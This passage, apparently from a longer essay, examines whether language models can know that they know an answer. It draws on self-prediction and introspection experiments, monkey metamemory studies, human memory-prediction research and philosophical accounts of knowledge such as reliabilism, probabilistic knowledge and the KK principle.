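A self-prediction can be useful without meeting that condition. Suppose a model silently attempts the Lloyd Webber question, and s measures how strongly its leading answer stands out. Training might teach it the rule

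prediction = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

where a and b are numbers fixed by training. An outsider who has only the question doesn't know s, so the model has privileged access. But the model may represent only the title and how strongly it stands out. The formula is the threshold rule with a sliding scale in place of a limit. The words "I can answer this" are about the model, but the training supplied those words, just as a programmer supplied "my activations were altered". Singh and colleagues say the same of models that predict the second letter of their reply by simulating the reply. Such a model has access that an outsider lacks, but it reads the letter off the simulated reply, which is a first-order state.

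A model can also represent something about itself without monitoring what it is doing. Singh and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose condos, refrigerators and holidays for 100 imaginary people. The choices followed randomly drawn weights for features of the options, and the model never saw these weights. The weights it reported correlated at 0.54 with those that drove its choices, and training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of choices not covered in that training. The model could not have worked out random weights from common sense, but it may have stored a fact about its preferences and recalled it when asked. Similarly, a model might reply "85%" because it has stored the fact that it is good at questions about musicals, without any information about how this particular retrieval went.

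### Monkeys that could decline a memory test

Animal researchers have argued over the same distinction. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, let monkeys decide whether to take a memory test. A monkey saw one of four pictures, and then the screen went blank for between 12.5 and 200 seconds. The monkey then usually chose between two flags to touch. One led to a test in which it could earn a peanut by picking the earlier picture out of all four. The other skipped the test and brought a pellet of ordinary food, which the monkey liked less. The monkey chose before the four pictures appeared, so its choice resembles a P(IK).

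The monkey skipped more tests after longer delays. Shea and Heyes (2009) point out in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* that it could have learned that tests go badly after a long wait, a rule that an observer timing the delay could also follow. But in about a third of the trials, only the test flag appeared, so the monkey had to take the test. Its accuracy on these forced tests fell as the delay grew, while its accuracy on tests it had chosen stayed high even after long delays. If it had chosen by the delay alone, it would have been equally accurate on forced and chosen tests after the same delay. Its choices therefore seem to have depended on how well it remembered the picture on each trial. Shea and Heyes find this plausible but would like to see the result in more than one monkey.

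In 2008, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that such results have a simpler, first-order explanation, because beliefs and desires come in different strengths. Applied to Hampton's test, a clear memory of the picture would make the monkey strongly expect a peanut, and a faint one would make it expect a peanut only weakly. If m is the strength of that expectation, from 0 to 1, the monkey takes the test when

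m × value of a peanut > value of a pellet

If a peanut is worth two pellets to the monkey, it takes the test whenever m is above one half. All these states are about pictures and food, not the monkey's memory. Park and colleagues trained their models with a reward of the same form, in which replying "No" earns a smaller but certain reward. A model could learn when to reply "Yes" the way Carruthers's monkey learns when to touch the flag.

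Comparative psychologists replied that Carruthers had relied on the field's oldest experiments, and that in later ones neither the stimuli nor the rewards could explain when monkeys declined a memory test. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested whether this behaviour carried over to new situations. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), monkeys also tended to decline tests when researchers had given them nothing to remember. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the test, whether the task required them to keep a picture in mind or only to recognise it.

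These findings count strongly against the idea that the monkeys follow an external cue such as the delay. They count less against an explanation based on memory strength, because a memory can be strong or weak in any of these tasks.

### Labels taken from hidden states

Researchers can test language models more directly by asking about their hidden states. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who showed a model sentences with labels computed from its hidden states and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Some labels came from a probe trained to separate descriptions of wrongdoing from harmless ones. The model predicted these well, but it could have done so by judging whether each sentence described wrongdoing. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, its output no longer matched anything meaningful in the sentences. The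 model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

Other labels came from the direction in which the hidden states varied most. A classifier that received only the input vectors, before the model's layers had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as the model did.

Singh and colleagues found much the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. For example, it might state that George Auriol worked in London when the model has learned that he worked in Paris. The model then had to predict, in three grades, how strongly its hidden states favoured each city. Two language models were right 42% to 54% of the time, and classifiers that received only two of the names involved were right 48% to 57% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers had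 far more training examples than the 30 in the models' prompts, but it shows that the names alone carry much of the information. Singh and colleagues suspect that this information is how often the names occur in text.

These results undermine any claim that a model has privileged access to its own state if the only evidence is that it predicts its own correctness accurately. They don't affect comparisons with trained outside predictors, because those comparisons already control for what can be inferred from the question.

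### Injected concepts and misleading prompts

Lindsey used a method in which the prompt doesn't contain the answer. To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the vector on some trials, and asked what it detected. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

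A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Injections also did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias toward "yes" as the explanation.

Lindsey includes a version of the second condition in his definition of introspective awareness and acknowledges that he has not directly shown that models meet it. He argues indirectly that injecting the concept of dust might push a model to talk about dust, but that the model must register something about its own state before it can report an injected thought. But a more elaborate threshold rule could also produce this report, by outputting "yes" whenever a concept is much more active than the context warrants and then naming that concept.

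Singh and colleagues tested whether such reports are specific to injections. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. When the model could report only an injected thought or nothing, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 10.9% of trials with a real one and on 48.5% of trials with the misleading prompt.

A model given only two options might reasonably choose the closer one, so the experiment also included a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's replies under one wording of the instructions.

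| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Gave a misleading prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Averaged over the three kinds of trial, the model answered correctly about 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After a real injection, it attributed the irregularity to the prompt almost as often as it reported an injected thought. With the other wording, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularities. The table only partly supports this, because the model replied "nothing" to most of the misleading prompts and reported an injected thought more than twice as often when there was one. They also caution that a model could represent its own states without being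 able to tell where they came from, so failing this test does not show that it lacks such representations.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and found no ability to report changes to their own computation. Their combined AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on two of the models detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was present in those two. One model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, even though the alterations were absent from its training. Training can therefore connect an internal signal to a report, and training in self-prediction may do the same. But the perfect score does not show that the model represents the alteration, because a good threshold rule could also achieve it.

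Neither Lindsey's successes nor these failures directly concern whether a model knows an answer. Lindsey's result makes it more credible that a report can depend on a hidden state that the text doesn't reveal, and a self-prediction based on retrieval would have to depend on such a state. Confusing an injection with a prompt may not matter for self-prediction, because someone who has just read the date of a premiere knows it as well as someone who remembers it, and both should predict success. It would matter if a low prediction reflected only that something is unusual. Fu and colleagues found that predictions dropped sharply when unrelated words preceded a question, as one would expect if that were so.

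### Evidence for a representation of knowing

Singh and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that would make it more plausible that a model represents its own state, though none would prove it. One is that the internal state generalises in a way that fits what it supposedly represents. A state that represents knowing should respond to facts the model remembers, sums it can do and answers it has just read. The signals found so far generalise only partly in this way. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions, and these carried over to simple arithmetic but hardly to word problems.

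The model should also use the state as information about itself. If researchers strengthened this state, the model should predict success more confidently, hedge less and decline fewer questions, while its preferred answer stayed the same. When Kumaran and colleagues intervened just before Gemma's answer, they affected abstention but not later confidence ratings, so they did not find one state at that point that influenced both.

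Researchers should also be able to separate knowing from a cue that usually accompanies it, such as how strongly one answer stands out. When asked to name a city in France, a model may spread its probability over Paris, Lyon and Marseille, so that no answer stands out even though it knows several correct ones. Conversely, researchers could steer a model towards "Lisbon" when they ask where Ilse Varga, an invented person, was born. A model that relies on the strength of its leading answer would predict failure for the French city and success for Varga's birthplace, while a model that represents what it knows should predict the opposite. The steering would have to change the model's choice of word without changing what it takes to be true, which is hard to guarantee. Using a common misconception instead of steering would not be a fair test, because people who are firmly mistaken also think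 they know.

Researchers can inspect every computation inside an open language model, which gives them an advantage over those who study animals. Singh and colleagues observe that the debate about animals advanced only when neural evidence joined the behavioural evidence.

### Whether the condition is too strong

The second condition may require more than self-knowledge does. Proust (2019) favours a functional definition of metacognition as a set of abilities that allow an individual to monitor and control its own cognitive activity. By this standard, a monkey that declines tests when its memory is weak has metacognition even if it has no concept of memory or of itself. A model whose self-predictions guide when it answers might qualify too. Inferential accounts of self-knowledge also do not require a dedicated mechanism for monitoring one's own mental states.

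Singh and colleagues largely accept this. They set inferential accounts aside and criticise only the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. They treat a separable mechanism as a practical sign of second-order representation, not as part of its definition. Their results therefore do not settle whether a model could know that it knows in some other way.

The objection is convincing against a demand for separate machinery, but less convincing against the requirement that the state be about the model. Knowing that one knows p is knowing something about oneself, and a state that represents only that the musical was *Sunset Boulevard*, however firmly, is about the musical rather than the model. Similarly, a monkey may manage its memory well without knowing that it remembers.

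However, what a state is about could depend on its function. Singh and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether content comes from the information a state carries, its function, its structure or its use. If function determines content, the value head of 2022 may represent something about the model, because training adjusted it to match the model's own rate of success. But it would then represent success, and a model can succeed without knowledge, for example when it names a composite number by luck.

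## From answering correctly to knowing

In Owain Evans's example, a model asked to name a composite number picks at random from 1 to 100. It will be right 74% of the time, so a prediction of 74% would be perfectly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model with calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows. The random picker shows a gap in this argument, because it predicts its own success but does not succeed through knowledge.

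### Correct answers without knowledge

A guess from a stereotype can be as stable as a memory, unlike a random picker's answers, which vary. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) discusses the statistical link between Italian names and birth in Rome. Suppose a model has learned nothing about an obscure chemist with an Italian surname and always gives her birthplace as Rome. If she was born there, all 30 samples are correct, the right P(IK) is 100%, and more sampling would not reveal that the model is guessing.

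The difference may be visible inside the model. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate sets of examples for exact recall, rules of thumb and guesswork. Middle-layer components mattered most for exact recall, while late-layer components at the last token were critical for the other two. A label that records only correctness doesn't distinguish these processes.

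On multiple-choice questions, a model can also be right by luck. If it picks one of four options at random and researchers record a single answer, it will be labeled correct on about a quarter of the questions. Sampling 30 independent answers to each question mostly solves this, because a model that picks at random has less than one chance in a thousand of getting more than half of them right. Sampling doesn't help if the model always picks option B, because it will be right all 30 times whenever B is correct.

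### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

The opposite error occurs when a model has learned a fact but a particular prompt fails to bring it out. Jiang (2019) pointed out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model might fail to complete "Obama is a _ by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a _". Any one prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. Better prompts raised accuracy on one collection of facts from 31.1% to 39.6%. A single prompt also tests stored knowledge and the ability to follow instructions together, as *Know2Guess* (2026) notes.

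In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recall the facts they encode, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. The passages averaged 116 words, so the models may have inferred some facts from context, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

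*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. It defines a model as knowing a fact to the extent that some score computed from the model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. But a probe on its hidden states ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer. For 9% of the questions across three models, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model did not produce it in any of 1,000 samples.

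Whether this counts as the model's knowledge is debatable, because the researchers supplied the missing answer and a separate classifier picked it out. Where there were few distinct wrong answers, the classifier could also have ranked the right one first by chance. But if the model does know these facts, a low P(IK) would correctly predict a wrong answer even though the model knows the right one.

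### What knowledge adds to a true answer

The traditional account, which *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies to language models, defines knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that this is not enough. In an example from *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), a man sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. His belief is justified and true, but it is true only by luck.

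Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, instead judge a belief by the process that produced it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which has strong support if it comes from a calibrated test but weak support if a model wrote it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. Many philosophers also require safety, which *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane, 2019) explains as the condition that one could not easily have been wrong.

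Fierro and colleagues consider several possible justifications for a model's answer, including training text that states the fact, reasoning that leads to it, and the model's own calibrated probability. Suppose a model answers *Sunset Boulevard* in 20 of 30 samples and gives wrong titles in the other 10. A probability of two thirds justifies being two-thirds confident in that title, but not stating it outright.

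Whether the process is reliable depends on how we describe it. The model answers this particular question correctly two times in three, but it might recall the titles of musicals correctly 95% of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Safety has a similar complication. In the usual definition, a belief is safe if there is no close possible world in which one holds it and it is false. Another draw might have produced *The Phantom of the Opera*, but *Sunset Boulevard* would still have been the musical that premiered that day. The model is therefore right whenever it answers *Sunset Boulevard*, and the answer passes trivially. MacFarlane notes that true mathematical beliefs pass trivially too. To capture the model's luck, the condition has to cover any answer the same method could easily have produced. The model then fails, because one draw in three is wrong.

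The model would pass if someone lowered the temperature to nearly zero and *Sunset Boulevard* was its most likely answer, because it would give that answer every time. But lowering the temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, so it would be odd to say that the model had gained knowledge. It makes more sense to judge what a model knows by its probabilities over all answers than by a single draw. A model that assigns the right title a probability of two thirds seems to fall short of knowing it.

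### The lottery ticket

A higher probability may not be enough either. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one wins. Before hearing the result, someone with a losing ticket can be 99.9% sure it has lost. On most views, they still don't know that it has. If every true belief with a probability of 99.9% were knowledge, they could know of each of the 999 losing tickets that it had lost, and then work out which ticket had won without hearing the result.

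Someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper does seem to know that their ticket lost, even if the newspaper misprints one result in 500. The probability of error is higher than before, so it can't explain the difference. One common explanation is that the newspaper's report depends on the draw, whereas the odds were the same whichever ticket won.

A guess based on a stereotype resembles the lottery case. If 99.9% of the people with a certain surname were born in one town, a model with only this information could name the town and almost always be right. A model that had learned a particular person's birthplace from a biography would be more like the newspaper reader. A P(IK) of 99.9% could be correct for both models.

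A model that predicts success only because it has answered 999 of 1,000 similar questions correctly has evidence like the ticket holder's. Training it to be confident only when its chance of being right is above 99.9% would make its predictions safer to rely on, but it still would not know that it will be right.

### What "90% likely that I know" could express

With Pr for probability, three claims are easy to confuse:

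KKp: the model knows that it knows p

K(Pr(Kp) = 0.9): it knows that it is 90% likely to know p

K(Pr(correct) = 0.9): it knows that it is 90% likely to answer correctly

A model can know that it knows p only if it does know p. A report of "90% likely that I know" can be well founded even when the model doesn't know p, and for a calibrated model this would happen in one out of ten such cases. The report therefore does not amount to knowing that one knows.

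Training on correct answers supports at most the third claim. Getting from there to the second requires two more numbers, the share of correct answers that rest on knowledge and the share of wrong answers where the model had the knowledge but failed to produce it:

Pr(Kp) = Pr(Kp | correct) · Pr(correct) + Pr(Kp | wrong) · Pr(wrong)

If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, and knows the relevant fact in 90% of those cases and in 30% of the cases where it answers incorrectly, the probability that it knows the fact is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84. The 2022 labels don't show how often the model knows the fact when its answer is correct or when it is incorrect.

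It is also disputed whether one can know something merely by having the right degree of confidence. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that one can. Easwaran (2018), in a review of *Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that she replaces the proposition as the object of knowledge with probabilistic content. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of the book, writes the content of "the probability that P is 0.6" as

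{μ : μ(P) = 0.6}

For Moss, the content of a 0.6 confidence in P is the set of all ways of assigning probabilities that give P a probability of 0.6. Believing that snow is likely is just having high confidence that it will snow, and requires no belief about frequencies or evidence. Greco's *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss* gives one motivation for this view, the truism that people can say what they believe and, in good cases, know what they are talking about.

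Moss does not count every justified probability judgment as knowledge. In an example that MacFarlane discusses, 60% of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying. This justifies 60% confidence that a spectator named Elwood climbed it. But on Moss's view, we don't know that he is 60% likely to have climbed it, because we can't rule out that he is an exception. By the same reasoning, a model that gives its answer a 90% chance of being correct only because it usually gets questions about musicals right might not know even that probability.

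MacFarlane is sympathetic to much of Moss's theory but sees a problem with it, because only truths can be known. Before looking at a tossed coin, a person seems to know that heads is 50% likely. After looking, they will know that heads is certain or that tails is, and so that heads is not 50% likely. These contents conflict, so we cannot consistently count both states as knowledge. MacFarlane also questions how safety applies to probabilistic contents, which describe states of information rather than possible worlds. Moss offers a way to evaluate these contents at worlds, but MacFarlane doubts that it works for all of them.

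A sampled P(IK) can avoid the coin problem. "I answer this question correctly in 90% of samples" is an ordinary claim about the model, and it stays true after one answer turns out to be right or wrong. If models can know anything about themselves, they could know this even if Moss's theory is wrong. But knowing their success rate is not the same as knowing that they know the answer.

### Changing the training label

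To bring the label closer to knowledge, researchers would first have to choose a definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions into tests for language models and surveyed 105 people about them, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The 2022 label is closest to the definition of knowledge as true belief, which 49% of the philosophers rejected. The most popular definition, accepted by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists, requires the belief to result from intellectual virtue, which Fierro and colleagues translate as aiming only at the truth. In the same survey, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said that current models know something.

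One option is to require correct answers under every wording. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) defines prompt-agnostic knowledge this way and sets a minimum probability for the right answer. This would remove most lucky multiple-choice answers, because a random guesser has one chance in 256 of getting four versions of a four-option question right if the options are reshuffled each time. But a model that picks numbers at random would name a composite number 74% of the time under any wording, and the answer for the chemist's birthplace would still be Rome. The requirement may also change few labels for recent models, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 tests.

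Accepting a correct answer to any one wording would recover some facts that the standard prompt misses. It would also accept more lucky guesses, because the random guesser has a 68% chance of getting at least one of the four versions right.

Reversing the question would expose the guess about the chemist, because associating Italian names with Rome is little help in naming her from a description that includes her birthplace. But requiring a correct answer in reverse could also exclude real knowledge. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, though models generally did no worse on reverse questions when they could choose the answer from a list.

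Another option is to test supporting facts. A model that names composite numbers at random would fail if it also had to say whether 51 and 53 are composite. But a model that correctly guesses that the chemist was born in Rome will also say, correctly, that she was born in Italy, so the test would need facts that do not follow from the guess. The requirement can also be too strict. When Fierro and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, it correctly said that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also said that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals under the definition that requires consistent beliefs, although it met two of the less strict definitions.

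Researchers can detect stereotypes directly by removing the information that a model would need for real recall. Fierro and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues (2024) that discards facts a model can still predict without critical parts of the question. If a model answers "Rome" for any Italian name, its correct answer about the chemist would not count. This test could wrongly exclude a fact that the model has learned but could also have guessed.

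Requiring a correct explanation for knowledge would exclude the cases in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), where models act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. The paper compares these to Gettier's cases. However, a model may recall a birthplace correctly without being able to say where it learned the fact, and it may invent a plausible explanation for a guess.

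Even a perfect label would not show how the model predicts it. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of its encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. A model trained on the stricter labels of Calderon and colleagues could therefore do well by judging how famous the subject is.

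## Whether inference from one's own cues can be knowing that one knows

Suppose researchers used a perfect label for knowledge to train a model until its claim "I know this one" was true 97 times in 100. They then found that the model inferred this claim from how famous the names in a question were and how readily an answer came up. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the model knew that it knew, even though its claims were accurate. The answer affects people too, because they often judge their own memory in much the same way.

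### When a reliable process is enough

Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, but even a good inference can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. In his 1979 essay "What Is Justified Belief?", Alvin Goldman therefore required an inference to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly gives true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. The model's inference seems to meet this condition, since it starts from truths, such as that Lloyd Webber is famous, and its conclusion is true in 97 cases out of 100. Under Goldman's condition, the believer doesn't have to be able to describe the process, and the same standard applies to beliefs about oneself.

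Philosophers who think knowledge requires more than reliability may not require the knower to describe the basis for a belief either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge uses "entitlement" for a warrant that the believer need not understand or even have access to. The belief must still be likely to be true in normal circumstances.

The reliabilist argument applies only when the model assigns the highest probabilities to knowing the answer, because even a well-calibrated "60% likely that I know" does not support the conclusion "I know this".

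Other philosophers argue that people, too, learn about their own minds by inference. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that we find out about ourselves much as we find out about others, from what we do and say. A common objection is that someone can silently think about tomorrow's shopping and know at once what they were thinking, before doing anything observable. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers avoids this objection by allowing more kinds of evidence, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. In his view, the mental system we use to interpret ourselves and others has no direct access to our judgments and decisions. In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), Quassim Cassam argues that we learn much of what is worth knowing about ourselves, such as whether we are generous, by inference, and that what we learn this way is still knowledge.

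Carruthers's account suits self-prediction better than Ryle's, because a model that predicts before it answers has not yet done anything it could observe. A familiarity signal could be its evidence, as a feeling is for a person. But Carruthers's account also requires the interpreting system to apply concepts such as belief and knowledge to the evidence, and a value head that turns a signal into a number may not do that.

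*Reading One's Own Mind* argues, partly by discussing schizophrenia and autism, against the view that people understand their own minds by applying the theory they use for other people's. But even if people have a separate way of monitoring themselves, inference about oneself might still give knowledge. People would just depend on it less than Carruthers thinks.

### Predicting one's own memory and someone else's

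Psychologists have tested how much people depend on such inference by having others predict what a person will remember. Vesonder and Voss (1985), in *On the ability to predict one's own responses while learning*, put participants in groups of three. The Learner studied 48 sentences over four rounds of study and testing, and predicted in each round whether they would recall each sentence. The Listener and the Observer also predicted the Learner's recall, but only the Listener heard the Learner's attempts.

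The Learner predicted only slightly better than the Listener, and both predicted better than the Observer. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review of this research by Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), reports that all three did about equally well in the first round, before there were any attempts to hear, and that all three overestimated the Learner. Studying the sentences oneself evidently gave little advantage. Predictions improved once there was a record of successes and failures, which the Listener had as well as the Learner.

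In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) compared people's feeling of knowing with statistics about other people. Students tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of Chile is, until they had failed on a set number. They then ranked the failed questions by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answers. Afterwards, two groups took a multiple-choice test, a third relearned the answers, and a fourth tried to identify the answers when they were flashed very briefly on a screen.

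The researchers also used earlier data from other people to rank each student's failed questions in two other ways, by the share of people who had recalled the answer and by the average feeling of knowing among those who had not. The table gives the average results for 168 students. The correlation is 0 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The last column converts the correlation into the share of question pairs, excluding ties, in which the higher-ranked question also had the better test result.

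| Ranking based on | Correlation with the student's results | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other people who recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

Someone who knew only how hard each question is for people in general would have predicted these students' results better than the students did, though the lead was clear only in the two multiple-choice groups. In the group that relearned the answers, ranking the questions by general difficulty and ranking them by the students' own feelings predicted the results equally well.

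When students compared a pair of questions a second time, they made the same choice 83% of the time, and nearly all the changes involved questions that were tied or adjacent in their ranking. Inconsistent judgments therefore do not seem to explain the students' lower accuracy. Their feelings agreed more with those of other people who had failed the same questions (a correlation of 0.41) than with their own later results (0.28). We would expect this if people judge what they know partly by cues that look the same to everyone.

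The students did have some information that the averages lacked. On pairs of questions of similar difficulty, their own feelings correlated with their results at 0.34, and general difficulty did so at 0.08. The 0.08 means little, because the researchers had chosen pairs that difficulty could hardly separate. Disagreement questions handicap the outside predictor in much the same way when one model predicts another. But the 0.34 is informative on its own. It means that the students put about two thirds of these pairs in the right order with almost no help from general difficulty.

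Nelson and colleagues suggest an ordinary source for such information. Someone judging whether they know the capital of Delaware can consider that they took a geography course at school, which an average over a hundred people doesn't reflect. A school friend would know about the course too, but the researchers count any personal knowledge that another person might lack as privileged access. The students' advantage therefore doesn't require information that nobody else could have.

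In a later experiment, people made the competing predictions individually. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, asked 106 people general-knowledge questions and had them predict, for the questions they missed, whether they would recognise the answer. For each person, an observer who had watched the attempts and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person made the same predictions. The people themselves were the most accurate, followed by the observers and then the judges. Both the people's and the observers' predictions were related to whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long they took to give up, and how plausible a wrong answer was. *Predicting others' memory performance* (2017) reports three experiments with word pairs in which people's predictions for others were better than chance but less accurate than the predictions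 people made for themselves.

People's advantage over observers therefore depends on what the observer has seen and what the task is, so it would be too strong to say that people hardly ever beat observers. The advantage nearly disappeared when the Listener heard the Learner's attempts, but it remained when observers watched someone fail to recall general knowledge.

Such an advantage is compatible with inference. *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others*, by Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers, describes people as estimating their own performance and another person's by the same kind of statistical reasoning, but with more signals about themselves, such as how long they took to find a solution and how confident they felt. In an image classification experiment, people began with predictions for someone else that were close to their predictions for themselves, and the two diverged as they saw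 more of the other person's results.

People may also draw different conclusions from the same cue. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment by Koriat and Ackerman in which students either memorised words at their own pace or watched a video of another student doing so. Students took a long study time as a sign that a word was hard when they judged their own learning, but assumed that more study would improve memory when they judged the student in the video. Students who had first memorised the words themselves judged the other student the way they judged themselves. Their own experience seems to have taught them a better rule, which they could apply to someone else.

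Wei and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence favours the view that people infer how well they have learned something, rather than reading it directly from their memory. Someone who denies that a model's inference from cues can be knowing that one knows would therefore have to deny it of people's inference too, which would count against a great deal of human self-knowledge.

This argument is weaker than it might seem, because many of the human predictions were also too inaccurate for a reliabilist to count as knowledge. Students who put 64% of pairs in the right order mostly had hunches. They did better on the two questions about which their feelings differed most. Among the 48 students who got different results on those two, the correlation was 0.77, which corresponds to about 88% of pairs in the right order.

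In many ordinary cases, people can also use a better method, which is trying to recall the answer. According to Wei and colleagues, Nelson and Dunlosky found that predictions made immediately after studying correlated at 0.38 with later memory, while those made after a short delay correlated at 0.90. The usual explanation is that, after a delay, people test themselves by trying to retrieve what they studied. So if inference from cues cannot give second-order knowledge, people who only feel that they would recognise the capital of Chile lack such knowledge, but someone who has just recalled that the capital is Santiago might still have it.

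### Finding out what one knows by looking at the world

Some philosophers think that the right way to find out whether one knows an answer is to try to recall it. The idea goes back to a remark by Gareth Evans in 1982. He noted that you consider the same things when asked whether you think there will be a third world war as when asked whether there will be one. On this view, called the transparency account of self-knowledge, your answer to the question about the world also tells you what you believe.

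Alex Byrne turned the idea into rules for forming beliefs. His rule for knowledge is "If p, believe that you know that p". Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, give the example of someone deciding whether to take an address book on holiday. The person recalls where each friend lives and concludes that they know all the addresses and can leave the book at home.

Conor McHugh reaches a related conclusion in *Self-Knowledge in Consciousness* (2008), that having a conscious thought can itself give one a reason to judge that one has it, without any inner observation of the thought. He later defended a version of the KK principle, arguing that knowing that one knows something requires no grounds beyond one's grounds for believing it.

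A model that predicts success from the topic or the fame of a name does not use any grounds for the answer. It may conclude that it knows which musical premiered on 10 December 1993 without having *Sunset Boulevard*, or any other title, in view. Even if this conclusion is knowledge, it is strictly a different piece of knowledge from the one in the KK principle. With "a" for a possible answer, the two are

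K(for some a, K(the answer is a))

for some a, KK(the answer is a)

A person with a word on the tip of their tongue may know that they know the answer, whatever it is. This differs from knowing that one knows a particular title, such as *Sunset Boulevard*, to be the answer. Inference from cues available before the answer can give at most the first kind of knowledge. A model could reach the second by producing the title and identifying it as the answer it had expected to know, but it would then be relying on the answer as well as the cues.

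Das and Salow compare Byrne's rule with the rule "If the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door". Someone who knows that the doorbell rang can follow the doorbell rule to a false belief, because a wiring fault may have rung the bell. Byrne's rule can't lead from knowledge to a false belief, because anyone who knows p and applies it concludes that they know p, which is true. A model that reasons "this question is about a famous composer, so I know the answer" is following something like the doorbell rule, because it may know that the composer is famous and still not know the answer.

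The model's conclusion could still be knowledge despite this difference. A fallible rule can give knowledge when it is reliable and the circumstances are normal. People who hear the doorbell normally know that someone is at the door, even though the bell could ring with no one there.

The defence of Byrne's rule also gives some support to inference from cues. Critics object that the rule's premise is no evidence for its conclusion, since the fact that a musical premiered in 1993 hardly indicates that anyone in particular knows it did. Das and Salow accept this but reply that following the rule can still be reasonable, partly because the beliefs it produces could not easily be false. If a rule can be acceptable for that reason, an objection to inference from fame must show that the inference could too easily lead to a false belief, not merely that fame is the wrong kind of ground.

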